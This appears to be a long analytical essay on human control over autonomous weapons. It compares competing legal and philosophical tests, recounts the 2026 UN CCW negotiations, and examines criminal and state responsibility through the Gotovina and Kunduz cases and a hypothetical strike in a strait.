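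The test also does not specify how much information is adequate. The crew of a ship's defensive gun cannot examine each incoming missile, but they know what is likely to be in range. Article 36 left the word "meaningful" open so that states could negotiate its content. This helped the phrase spread, but it also let governments with very different policies adopt it. China has consistently told the UN expert group that these weapons must stay under meaningful human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. But China's 2022 list of the features of an unacceptable weapon included being impossible to stop once started. The weapon used by the officer in the strait does not have that feature while the radio link works, because she can still stop it.

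### Appropriate levels of judgement

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that the appropriate level varies between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

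The same paper distinguished judgement from control, arguing that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little or no judgement if she reflexively presses a button to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. Roff and Moyes had made almost the same point about pressing a fire button. The two sides draw different conclusions because, in the American view, people can exercise enough judgement before activating the weapon, when they decide how, where and why to use it.

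Other parts of the directive are more specific. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or request the operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this in urgent cases. The weapon in the strait would need that review, but a gun that defends a ship under its crew's supervision would not. The directive also requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes how this framework shapes acquisition, training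 and use. The directive's supporters believe these duties together make the test sufficient.

The directive's weakness is that it sets no minimum level of judgement and leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate for its own weapons. The choice of words can also matter outside the directive. In *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026), Laura Varella quotes the alleged wording of OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon, which would bar the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The 2023 directive requires human judgement rather than human control, so if that wording is accurate, it is unclear how much the clause rules out.

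### Control spread across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof thinks the debate has focused too much on the person who releases the weapon. In *Autonomous weapons*, an August 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog, she describes a routine mission by a crewed F-16, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. A headquarters has already approved the target, a military compound. The aircraft carries bombs that steer to coordinates by satellite signal, and it flies at night through heavy rain, under cloud.

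Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact aim point, a choice of weapons, the weather forecast and an estimate of civilian harm, which is low as long as the crew follow the planners' precautions. "Finding" the target mostly means flying to within the bomb's range. The pilot cannot see the compound and relies on headquarters and the aircraft's systems for the correct location. Because the risk to civilians is low, he may be free to strike without seeking further approval. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, he presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself. He does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any point.

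Ekelhof thinks one could argue either way about whether this pilot has meaningful control. He presses the switch on a computer's cue, which is hardly an informed decision, but he expects a particular effect on a known target. She would rather ask how the armed force as a whole controls the critical decisions. Other people set the objective, approved the target, estimated the harm and weighed it against the advantage, some of them before anyone had chosen a weapon. Judging control by looking only at the pilot and the bomb leaves out their work, and she warns that rules based on such a misunderstanding could weaken existing law.

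Her test therefore covers every level, from strategic aims to individual engagements. It does not set a threshold, but she accepts that the idea of meaningful human control could still help to set one.

The F-16 case shows that the person who releases a weapon, in this case the pilot, need not be the person who selects the target. But somebody still chose the compound, so the case does not show that a target can be selected without anyone choosing it. In the strait, people chose the category, the profile, the area and the moment of activation, but nobody chose the particular vehicle at 14:20.

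Distributed control can also leave nobody in control of the strike. The B-2 crew that bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 were in much the same position as Ekelhof's pilot. They relied on reviewers, who relied on databases that still listed the embassy at its old address. Something similar could happen in the strait if the testers assumed that the officer would count the lorries, while she assumed that the approved profile already allowed for them.

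An automatic transcript of the UN talks in September 2026, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records delegates arguing about what makes human control sufficient. The draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh objected that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural". The United Kingdom worried instead that focusing narrowly on one point in a weapon's life would miss other controls that help forces obey the law.

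Ekelhof could reply that examining the bomber crew more closely would not have saved the embassy, whereas examining the whole process might have. That is a good answer, but it suggests her approach needs an extra condition. Each fact on which a strike's lawfulness depends, such as what the object is and who is near it, should have a particular person who must check it and can stop the strike. The reviewers in Belgrade could have met this condition by asking a diplomat. Meeting it for the vehicle at 14:20 would require someone to look at the vehicle.

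### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a test of human control adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. The test does not depend on when anyone presses a button. Under the theory, people control their behaviour if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. A driver who would brake if a child ran into the road is responding to reasons even when no child appears.

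Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The system here includes the people and institutions around the weapon. If one reason is to spare civilians, the weapon should hold fire when the vehicle is civilian. The weapon in the strait holds fire on most civilian lorries but not on one with a folded crane, and it doesn't respond to a crew with its hands up.

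Their other condition, tracing, is that the system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may hold her responsible for its behaviour. The officer would not qualify if nobody had told her the error rates. An engineer who knew the error rates but had never heard of the busy coast might not qualify either.

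The two philosophers consider these conditions sufficient because together they connect the machine's behaviour to human values and to a person who can answer for it. The conditions also help to identify nominal review. An officer who would approve anything adds nothing to tracking, because she would approve a strike on a school bus as readily as one on a launcher. An armed force that plants known civilian sites in its reviewers' queue is in effect measuring how well the whole system tracks.

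However, tracking comes in degrees, and the theory sets no minimum. A very accurate weapon could also track most of the relevant reasons with nobody watching it. Some people will see this as a merit of the theory and others as a fatal flaw.

### When the commander and the operator disagree

A system cannot respond to everyone's reasons if they conflict. For example, a commander may want all the launchers destroyed before dusk, while the officer watching the video wants to hold fire because the crew may be surrendering.

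Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio addressed part of this problem in a 2020 article on self-driving cars, which orders reasons by how closely they relate to what the system does. In the strait, the officer's intention to stop this strike would be closest, followed by the commander's plan and then society's interest in protecting civilians. This ordering helps designers identify whose reasons a weapon follows, but being closer does not make a reason more important.

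The law settles some of these conflicts. If the crew are surrendering, the officer must cancel the attack, whatever the commander wants. If the commander has suspended attacks for a ceasefire, the officer may not fire, even if she wants to. When striking and waiting would both be lawful, military discipline usually requires the officer to follow the commander's decision. One practical arrangement would let either of them stop a strike but require both to agree before one starts. Some launchers would escape because an officer was too cautious, but a single person's mistake would be less likely to kill a lorry driver.

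Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's test requires a weapon to track *moral* reasons, so one that carried out a commander's wish to terrorise lorry drivers would fail. This is sensible, but people must agree on which reasons are good before they can apply the test. Governments that disagree about whether an export terminal is a lawful target would also disagree about whether a weapon that attacks it is tracking the right reasons.

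### The four tests applied to the strait

The table compares three ways of attacking the vehicle at 14:20. In the first, the officer activates the weapon with the loose profile on the busy coast at 13:00, and nobody watches it. In the second, she uses the same profile on the quiet stretch with 40 lorries. Every 20 minutes, after a new traffic count, she must confirm that the weapon should continue, or it stops searching. In the third, there is no autonomous weapon. Software flags the vehicle, and she orders a missile strike after looking at a cropped image for 20 seconds. The table's verdicts are inferences, because the tests' supporters have not judged this case.

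| Test | Busy coast, one activation | Quiet stretch, renewed every 20 minutes | Software's suggestion, approved in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36: meaningful control over each attack | Insufficient | Probably insufficient | Insufficient |
| Pentagon: appropriate levels of judgement | Design may pass, use probably fails | Probably sufficient | Design passes, her review may not |
| Ekelhof: control across the process | Probably insufficient | Probably sufficient | Depends on earlier checks |
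| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking and tracing | Tracing may pass, tracking fails | Tracing passes, tracking is partial | Probably fails both |

The mission on the busy coast comes closer to passing the American test than any of the others. The weapon stays within its area and its two hours, as the directive requires. If the officer knows that 31 per cent of the matches will be lorries and activates it anyway, she has exercised judgement, but badly. Her decision is easier to fault under the law of war than under the word "appropriate". Her knowledge of the error rate also helps with tracing, since she understood the weapon and can answer for the result. It doesn't help with tracking, because the weapon still attacks lorries that she has every reason to spare. Under Ekelhof's approach, the force probably controlled everything except whether the weapon distinguished launchers from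 lorries.

The views differ most on the quiet stretch, where only 4 per cent of matches are expected to be lorries. The Pentagon would probably be satisfied with a tested weapon, a limited mission and fresh information. Article 36 would probably not be, because the weapon could strike two launchers in different places between one confirmation and the next. Under Ekelhof's approach, the mission would probably be acceptable if testers, planners and the officer had all done their parts, but the mission would fail the extra condition that somebody must check what each object is. Tracking is only partial because, although the officer can respond to diverted traffic within 20 minutes, the weapon cannot respond to a surrender between confirmations.

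This disagreement is about why human judgement matters. If it matters only because it reduces wrongful deaths, the quiet mission could be better than a tired crew choosing each target by hand. If nobody should be killed unless a person has considered that particular attack, the weapon's accuracy cannot make up for the missing judgement. Experiments could help to settle which approach causes fewer wrongful deaths, but not whether a person must consider each attack.

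The third arrangement involves the most direct human decision, but it may provide less control than the second. Article 36 would reject it if the officer cannot tell why the software flagged the vehicle. Under the directive, a weapon that strikes only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, so it generally avoids the senior review. But under the American paper of 2018, her approval would involve little judgement if it was a reflex. Ekelhof would consider the work analysts had already done on this launcher. The table's verdict on tracking and tracing assumes that they had done little, and that the officer knows neither the software's error rate nor enough about the vehicle to reject it as a target.

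### What states agreed in September 2026

The UN expert group has tried to find wording that supporters of all these views can accept. One of its guiding principles of 2019 was that interaction between humans and machines could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. Article 36 (2019) pointed out that the principle linked this interaction to legal compliance but gave little guidance on how to ensure control. The principle's reference to the "operational context" could mean a specific use of the weapon or merely its use at sea.

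The chair's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Varella reports that in March 2026 the United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations considered that too weak. At the final session, the chair proposed "control and human judgment".

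The new word order separates "human" from "control". In a statement to the group, Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended attaching "human" to both words. Israel preferred the new phrase because the old one could suggest that people must continuously control a weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom added that human mechanisms are only part of the control a force may need. Greece accepted the change because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

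Delegates also disagreed about what control should cover. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC held that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, arguing that in air defence there may be only seconds to intervene. But the proposal need not have meant constant control, because a crew that cannot judge each missile can still switch off the gun when an airliner approaches.

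The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, though the talks ended early the next morning, after the chair had suggested "stopping the clock", a diplomatic way of extending a meeting past its deadline. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. The report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. It specifies how people exercise them, lists relevant measures, and requires that people be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. A further United Nations transcript records that when the chair revised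 the draft on 3 September, he explained that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. The ability to understand the weapon is not enough for tracing, which requires a person who actually understands it.

The final text is weaker than the draft the chair circulated on 7 July. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The group removed references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Roff and Moyes had made predictable and reliable technology a condition of meaningful control. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the July draft's requirements on testing, predictability and reliability essential to meaningful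 human control.

Shortly before the adoption, Turkey said that the text's references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. On this reading, the mission on the quiet stretch could well comply. The mission might not satisfy Bangladesh, which had wanted human judgement to stay meaningful in the circumstances in which force is applied.

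The chair also put on record that the disputed exclusion for a "specific group of targets" covers a formation that people have themselves identified, but not a category from which the weapon selects targets. The text should therefore apply to the strait mission.

### The two-year mandate

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that it, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate for a new protocol.

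The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. A News reports that the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028 and that a binding protocol remains possible. After some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", participants settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, or "elaborate", according to WFTV. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from formally reviewing the existing convention, which is the purpose of such conferences.

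Support for a treaty was much broader than this result suggests. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour during the conference. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to A News. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision the others all support. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the proposed binding approach.

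### Should the rules be binding?

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It considers human control important for compliance but wants each state to choose its form and method. It also argued that autonomous weapons can have advantages for complying with the law. ThePrint reports that the United States also considers existing law sufficient. Turkey opposes using the group's work as a basis for a treaty. It also insisted that the report not restrict legitimate research or require anyone to share source code or training data.

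Supporters of a treaty accept that existing law applies, but they think it leaves too much to interpretation. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. In the strait, one ally could require a decision before each strike while another allowed four strikes after a single activation, and both could claim to follow the same rules. Panama argued that human control is also needed to determine who is legally responsible when the use of a weapon breaks the law. Campaigners add that armed forces are already adopting these weapons, and that practices will be harder to change once established.

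Austria's argument is strong, but making the September text binding would not fully address it. Russia, Turkey and Bangladesh could all ratify a treaty requiring "control and human judgment" and still disagree about what it required. A treaty would settle more if it contained specific rules, such as the ICRC's proposals to ban weapons that target people or to limit targets to objects that are military by nature. A reviewer could check compliance with such rules more easily than with a general duty of control. But they are much harder to agree on, and neither was in the draft that reached the final session.

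The states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the convention. Many governments did this with anti-personnel mines. They considered the convention's 1996 protocol on mines too weak and agreed on a separate, complete ban the next year. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, although it probably influenced some countries that stayed out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn from it, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could set clear rules for its members, but it might not bind the armed forces most likely to use such weapons.

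## Assigning responsibility for an unlawful strike

Suppose the vehicle at 14:20 is a cement lorry. It matches the loose profile, and the weapon destroys it on the busy coast, killing the driver. His family want to know who is to blame, who will pay and whether anyone will go to prison. These are separate questions, because a state can break the law of armed conflict and owe compensation even if nobody in its forces has committed a crime.

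### What the state answers for

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Its armed forces' acts are attributable to it even if a soldier exceeds his orders, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeats this rule for war. The state therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming the weapon or a disobedient officer, and the family need not identify who in the chain was at fault.

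State responsibility requires a breach, which usually does not require intent. But the duty to verify targets covers only what is feasible. On the busy coast, a breach is fairly easy to show because the force's own tests implied that 31 per cent of matches would be lorries. On the quiet stretch, where the force had a fresh traffic count and the expected share of lorries was 4 per cent, the state could argue that it took every feasible precaution. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target violates the principle of distinction.

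A victim's family may receive no compensation even when the breach is clear. Their government could claim on their behalf, but the International Court of Justice can hear the case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there over the airliner that USS *Vincennes* shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Relatives had also sued in American courts, but in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court rejected their claims against the government, which is immune from suits over combat activities, and against the companies that built the ship's Aegis system.

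### When a killing is a war crime

In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict. But US Central Command did not consider the strike a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received disciplinary or administrative penalties, and none faced criminal charges.

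The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), draws a similar line. Article 8 makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. In wars between states, it is also a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. The words "clearly" and "overall" are not in the Protocol's rule on proportionality, so an attack can be disproportionate without being a crime under the Statute.

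The default mental element under Article 30 is intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or knows that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which ICC judges have read as virtual certainty. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court's case against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, confirmed that this standard excludes recklessness. It also excludes *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept that covers someone who foresees a possible harm and accepts it. The standard may be stricter for attacks on civilians. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, writes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that war crimes of this kind require direct intent, citing a 2008 decision in the Katanga case.

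| The officer's state of mind | Enough for the crime of attacking civilians at the ICC? |
|---|---|
| She wants to kill lorry drivers to frighten others | Yes |
| She wants only launchers but is virtually certain the weapon will hit a lorry | Disputed |
| She knows there is a serious risk to lorries and accepts it | Probably not |
| She should have counted the lorries but did not think of it | No |
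| She counted carefully and the count was wrong | No |

On the busy coast, a mission limited to four strikes has about a 75 per cent chance of destroying at least one lorry, which is a serious risk but not a virtual certainty. If the officer launches ten such missions, and their results are independent, the chance that they destroy no lorries is about one in a million. By the tenth mission she therefore knows, rather than merely suspects, that her missions destroy lorries. A prosecutor would still have to persuade the judges that she was directing attacks against lorries even though she was looking for launchers.

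Another court might convict her more readily. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, under a standard derived from Additional Protocol I, which punishes "wilful" attacks on civilians. The trial judges held that "wilful" covers recklessness and that indiscriminate attacks may count as direct attacks on civilians.

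The crime of disproportionate attack does not fit the lorry strike well, because the weapon struck the lorry itself. It could apply if a court treated the whole mission as one attack on the launchers and the driver's death as incidental. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the officer knew the loss of about one lorry would be clearly excessive compared with the destruction of about three launchers. The crime fits better if the weapon hits a real launcher at a crowded petrol station and the officer knew that it would.

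Under Article 32 of the Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the mental element, even if the mistake was unreasonable. An officer who carelessly but sincerely believed that no lorry would match the target profile did not intend to attack one. Judges may refuse to believe her if she had overwhelming evidence to the contrary. National military law can also punish carelessness, for example as dereliction of duty or negligent killing.

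### Other people in the chain

The officer might also be liable for failing to act. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* introduces an article in which Bo imagines a weapon programmed to attack tanks that targets a bus full of civilians, and asks whether someone who does not stop it commits a war crime. If the officer sees the cement lorry on her screen and leaves the weapon running, she is no longer mistaken about what it will hit. But according to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), it seems that only crimes defined by a result can be committed by omission. The Protocol's crimes require death or serious injury, whereas the Rome Statute punishes directing an attack, whether or not it hurts anyone. An officer who only watches may therefore be easier to convict under the Protocol's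 definition.

The official who approved the loose profile was less directly involved in the strike. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime is guilty if he acts "for the purpose of facilitating" it, but the official's purpose was to destroy launchers. If he knew the error rate and left it out of the officer's briefing, he is more to blame than she is, yet he may still not be guilty of assisting a crime under Article 25.

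The lawyers who reviewed the weapon are in a similar position. Bo quotes Paola Gaeta, an Italian scholar of international criminal law, who suggests that if the duty to review weapons binds the individuals involved as well as the state, a serious failure could make them criminally responsible. The Rome Statute does not currently include such a crime.

The ICC cannot try the manufacturer, because it only tries people. It could in theory charge the manufacturer's engineers, but a war crime has to be connected to an armed conflict, and they may have finished the software in peacetime. In the United States, at least, a negligence claim would face the obstacles that defeated the families in *Koohi*. The armed force may be better placed than the family to sue the manufacturer, because it has a contract with the company.

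The commander who ordered "Stop the missile fire" gave a lawful order. He would share in a crime if he told the officer to attack the lorries, or to continue a mission he knew was certain to kill civilians unlawfully. Otherwise, a prosecutor would have to argue that he failed in his duty to control his subordinates.

### What a superior must have known

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective command and control, if the crimes result from his failure to control them properly. He must have known, or in the circumstances "should have known", that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes. He must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes or to refer the matter for investigation. A civilian superior, such as a defence minister, must have known or consciously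 disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.

The Yugoslavia tribunal asked instead whether a commander "had reason to know", which required him to have some warning in his possession. The ICC's wording seems to require him to do more to find out. Suppose three missions in a row leave burnt-out lorries on the coast road, and the damage reports sit unread in the commander's inbox. Those reports count as a warning under either test. If the staff never wrote such reports because he never asked for any, only the ICC's wording might cover his case.

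Commanders can also argue that they responded adequately to warnings about their troops' crimes. In 2016, ICC judges convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, for crimes by his troops in the Central African Republic. The appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two in 2018, mainly because they found that the trial judges had wrongly assessed whether he took all the measures that were reasonable for a commander far from his troops.

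The main difficulty in the strait case is that Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate. A paper from Rethinking SLIC, a research project on secondary liability for international crimes, points out that a robot has no guilty mind, so its commander may have no underlying crime to answer for. The officer, unlike the weapon, is the commander's subordinate. If she was certain that civilians would die and carried on, he may have to answer for her crime. If she was only careless, she committed no crime, and Article 28 does not cover his failure to supervise her. He would still be in breach of Article 87 of the Protocol, which requires commanders to prevent and suppress breaches, and his own state could discipline him.

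### How changed facts move the blame

In the basic case, whoever decided to use the loose profile among 400 lorries bears most of the blame. That includes the officer if she knew what the error rate meant for that coast. If the planners knew and told her only that the weapon "clears 99.5 per cent of lorries", much of the blame shifts to them, although she could have asked how many lorries there were.

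If a state party never carried out the legal review of the weapon, it has breached Article 36 of the Protocol even if the weapon never hits a lorry. The missing review does not make the officer a criminal if she reasonably assumed it had been done. If she knew it had not, she had good reason to doubt the weapon, but using it despite that doubt amounts to recklessness at most. The family would also have to show that a review would have made a difference. This is easy if the review would have limited the loose profile to roads with little traffic, but hard if the reviewers would have approved the mission anyway.

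Now suppose the commander approved a search of the quiet stretch, and a staff officer moved the search area to the busy coast without asking because the launchers had driven there. The commander's approval was based on 40 lorries, so it does not cover 400. The staff officer is responsible for the change, and so is the activating officer if the new coordinates were on her screen and she did not compare them with the order. The state is still responsible for the conduct of both officers.

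A hidden software fault can leave nobody in the force to blame. Suppose an update makes every vehicle with a wet roof match the profile, no reasonable test would have found the fault, and the weapon hits civilian vehicles in the rain. Nobody who sent the weapon had the knowledge a war crime requires, and the state may have taken every feasible precaution. If the manufacturer's engineers had discovered the fault and concealed it to protect a contract, they could face charges of fraud or manslaughter under national law. If the testers never tried the weapon in rain, they and the state are responsible for that failure, because rain is foreseeable.

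### Gotovina and the 200-metre rule

Courts seldom have a confession, so they infer what a commander intended from what his forces hit. The case of Ante Gotovina shows how difficult this is. The Croatian general commanded the southern part of Operation Storm, the August 1995 offensive that retook the Krajina region from Serb forces. His artillery shelled the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac.

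The trial judges measured how far each known impact was from the nearest legitimate target. They accepted that a shell landing within 200 metres had been aimed at that target, and treated anything further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. Voudouri's case study for the ICRC's online casebook, *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, reproduces the main passages of the judgment. In April 2011 the judges convicted Gotovina of crimes including persecution and deportation and sentenced him to 24 years. According to tportal's *Gotovina defence*, his lawyers replied that only 5 per cent of more than 1,205 projectiles, or about 60, had landed outside the 200-metre limit.

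Nobody at the trial had proposed the 200-metre limit that the judges applied, according to the appeal judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY, 2012). A Dutch artillery expert had described a gun firing from 14.5 kilometres. Internal factors could shift its impacts by up to 55 metres, and wind, temperature and other external factors by 18 to 60 metres each. Errors grow with distance, and the Croatian guns and rocket launchers were 18 to 27 kilometres from their targets, where the distance was known. Gotovina's artillery chief gave a range error of 70 to 75 metres, while a Canadian officer who had been in Knin considered 400 metres acceptable for a first shot. The trial judges had also applied the same limit to all four towns, although the guns were at different distances and nobody had established the wind conditions.

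All five appeal judges agreed that the trial judges had erred in deriving the standard, but they disagreed about what the remaining evidence proved. Gotovina argued that only 13 impacts would have fallen outside a 400-metre limit, while the prosecution maintained that some shells had landed 700 or 800 metres from any legitimate target. Three judges held that the gunners might have been firing at moving military vehicles, and that without a dependable error range even the distant impacts left reasonable doubt. They acquitted Gotovina and the Croatian police commander Mladen Markač over two strongly worded dissents, as International Law Observer's *Appeals Chamber Acquits and Orders Release of Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012) records.

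The unanimous part of the judgment is persuasive. The acquittal is more debatable because the evidence of moving targets was thin. It consisted largely of a police car that the artillery hit and some military vehicles that passed through Knin on the second day.

A court examining the strait would face the same problem, with destroyed lorries as evidence instead of shell craters. One destroyed lorry proves very little about anyone's intent. At the tested error rate, ten missions with the loose profile on the quiet stretch would be expected to destroy one or two lorries. If the weapons destroyed eight, the tests were wrong, the traffic was heavier than the officer claimed, or somebody had changed the profile. To decide which, the court would need to know the error rate under that day's conditions, which the judges in *Gotovina* lacked.

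### The Kunduz air strike of 2009

On 3 September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers. The tankers became stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base near Kunduz, and the insurgents called in villagers to siphon off the fuel. The base's commander, whom German courts call Colonel K., feared an attack with vehicles full of explosives. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) reconstructs the night in detail.

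A surveillance aircraft showed the tankers and many people around them. An informant said only insurgents were there, and the colonel had someone phone him at least seven times to check this. To obtain American jets, the colonel declared that his troops were in contact with the enemy, which was not literally true. The pilots suggested flying low to disperse the crowd, but the colonel refused. At 1.49 a.m. the pilots dropped two 500-pound bombs on his order.

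The dead included Abdul Hanan's sons, who were 12 and 8. Nobody has established how many people died. The German prosecutor thought about 50 people had been killed or injured, an Afghan commission counted 30 civilians and 69 insurgents among the dead, and the UN mission reported 74 dead civilians. Germany paid $5,000 each to the families of 91 of the dead and to 11 injured people, as a gesture rather than a legal obligation.

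Germany's federal prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010. Under German law, the colonel must have been certain that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm, and the prosecutor believed his account that he had expected none. The hour, the distance to the nearest village and the informant's record supported this account. The prosecutor added that, even if the colonel should have foreseen it, killing several dozen civilians would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage. The prosecutor also considered any breach of NATO's rules of engagement irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful.

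A parliamentary inquiry judged the same breach differently, finding in 2011 that the colonel had made procedural mistakes and partly violated the rules of engagement, and that the strike could not be considered proportionate and should not have been ordered. It still called his decision understandable, because he had acted to the best of his knowledge to protect his soldiers. The heaviest political penalties were for how information was handled afterwards. The armed forces' chief of staff and a senior official lost their posts in November 2009 over withheld reports, and the former defence minister resigned from the cabinet.

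Hanan also sued Germany for compensation. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice held that individuals cannot claim damages directly under the law of armed conflict and that German state liability law does not cover combat abroad. In any case, it found no breach of duty by the colonel. It left open whether Germany could be sued at all for an operation under NATO command.

At the European court, Hanan challenged only the quality of the criminal investigation. Five governments argued that the UN Security Council had ultimate authority over the force, so the complaint should not be brought against Germany. The court decided in February 2021 that Germany had been obliged to investigate, partly because only Germany could prosecute its soldiers, but found no violation. Rešlová's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* reproduces passages in which the judges criticised the colonel's involvement in interviews about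 his own strike. They held that this had not undermined the result, because the finding about his state of mind rested on radio recordings and thermal images that nobody could have altered.

*ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case*, by ECCHR, a Berlin legal organisation that supported Hanan, accuses the German government and military of repeatedly putting their own interests before prosecution. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) also considers the finding of no violation unconvincing. Recordings are better evidence of what the colonel was told than of what he should have asked. One discussion question in Rešlová's case study is whether the low pass he refused could have helped verify the target. If the people on the sandbank had scattered like frightened villagers, he might have learned something about who they were that further calls to the same informant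 would not have told him.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons could leave no one who could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He held that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned of the weapon's limits, or if it learns and makes choices they could not predict. It would also be unfair to blame the commander if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because he does not control its choice. The machine can't be held responsible either, because it makes no sense to punish something that can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

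His argument concerns machines far more independent than the one in the strait, which applies a profile that people wrote and tested. The legal version of the argument does not require such independence. According to Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, if an algorithm carries out the conduct, or a human does so in reliance on one, no human being has the mental state the crime requires, which describes the cement lorry case quite well.

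Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, replied in 2023 that the law already allows such gaps in responsibility. A soldier who sincerely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. He argued that a gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers, and that more accurate weapons could make it smaller.

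Bo answers that nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors for comparison, and that the errors are hard to separate. In the strait, the software produced the false match, the testers chose the threshold and the staff supplied the traffic count. Bo also does not accept that the existing gap is inevitable. Quoting Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, she describes how the analyst, the commander and the intelligence staff behind a strike can each believe that someone else made the mistake, and software adds more people who can believe this.

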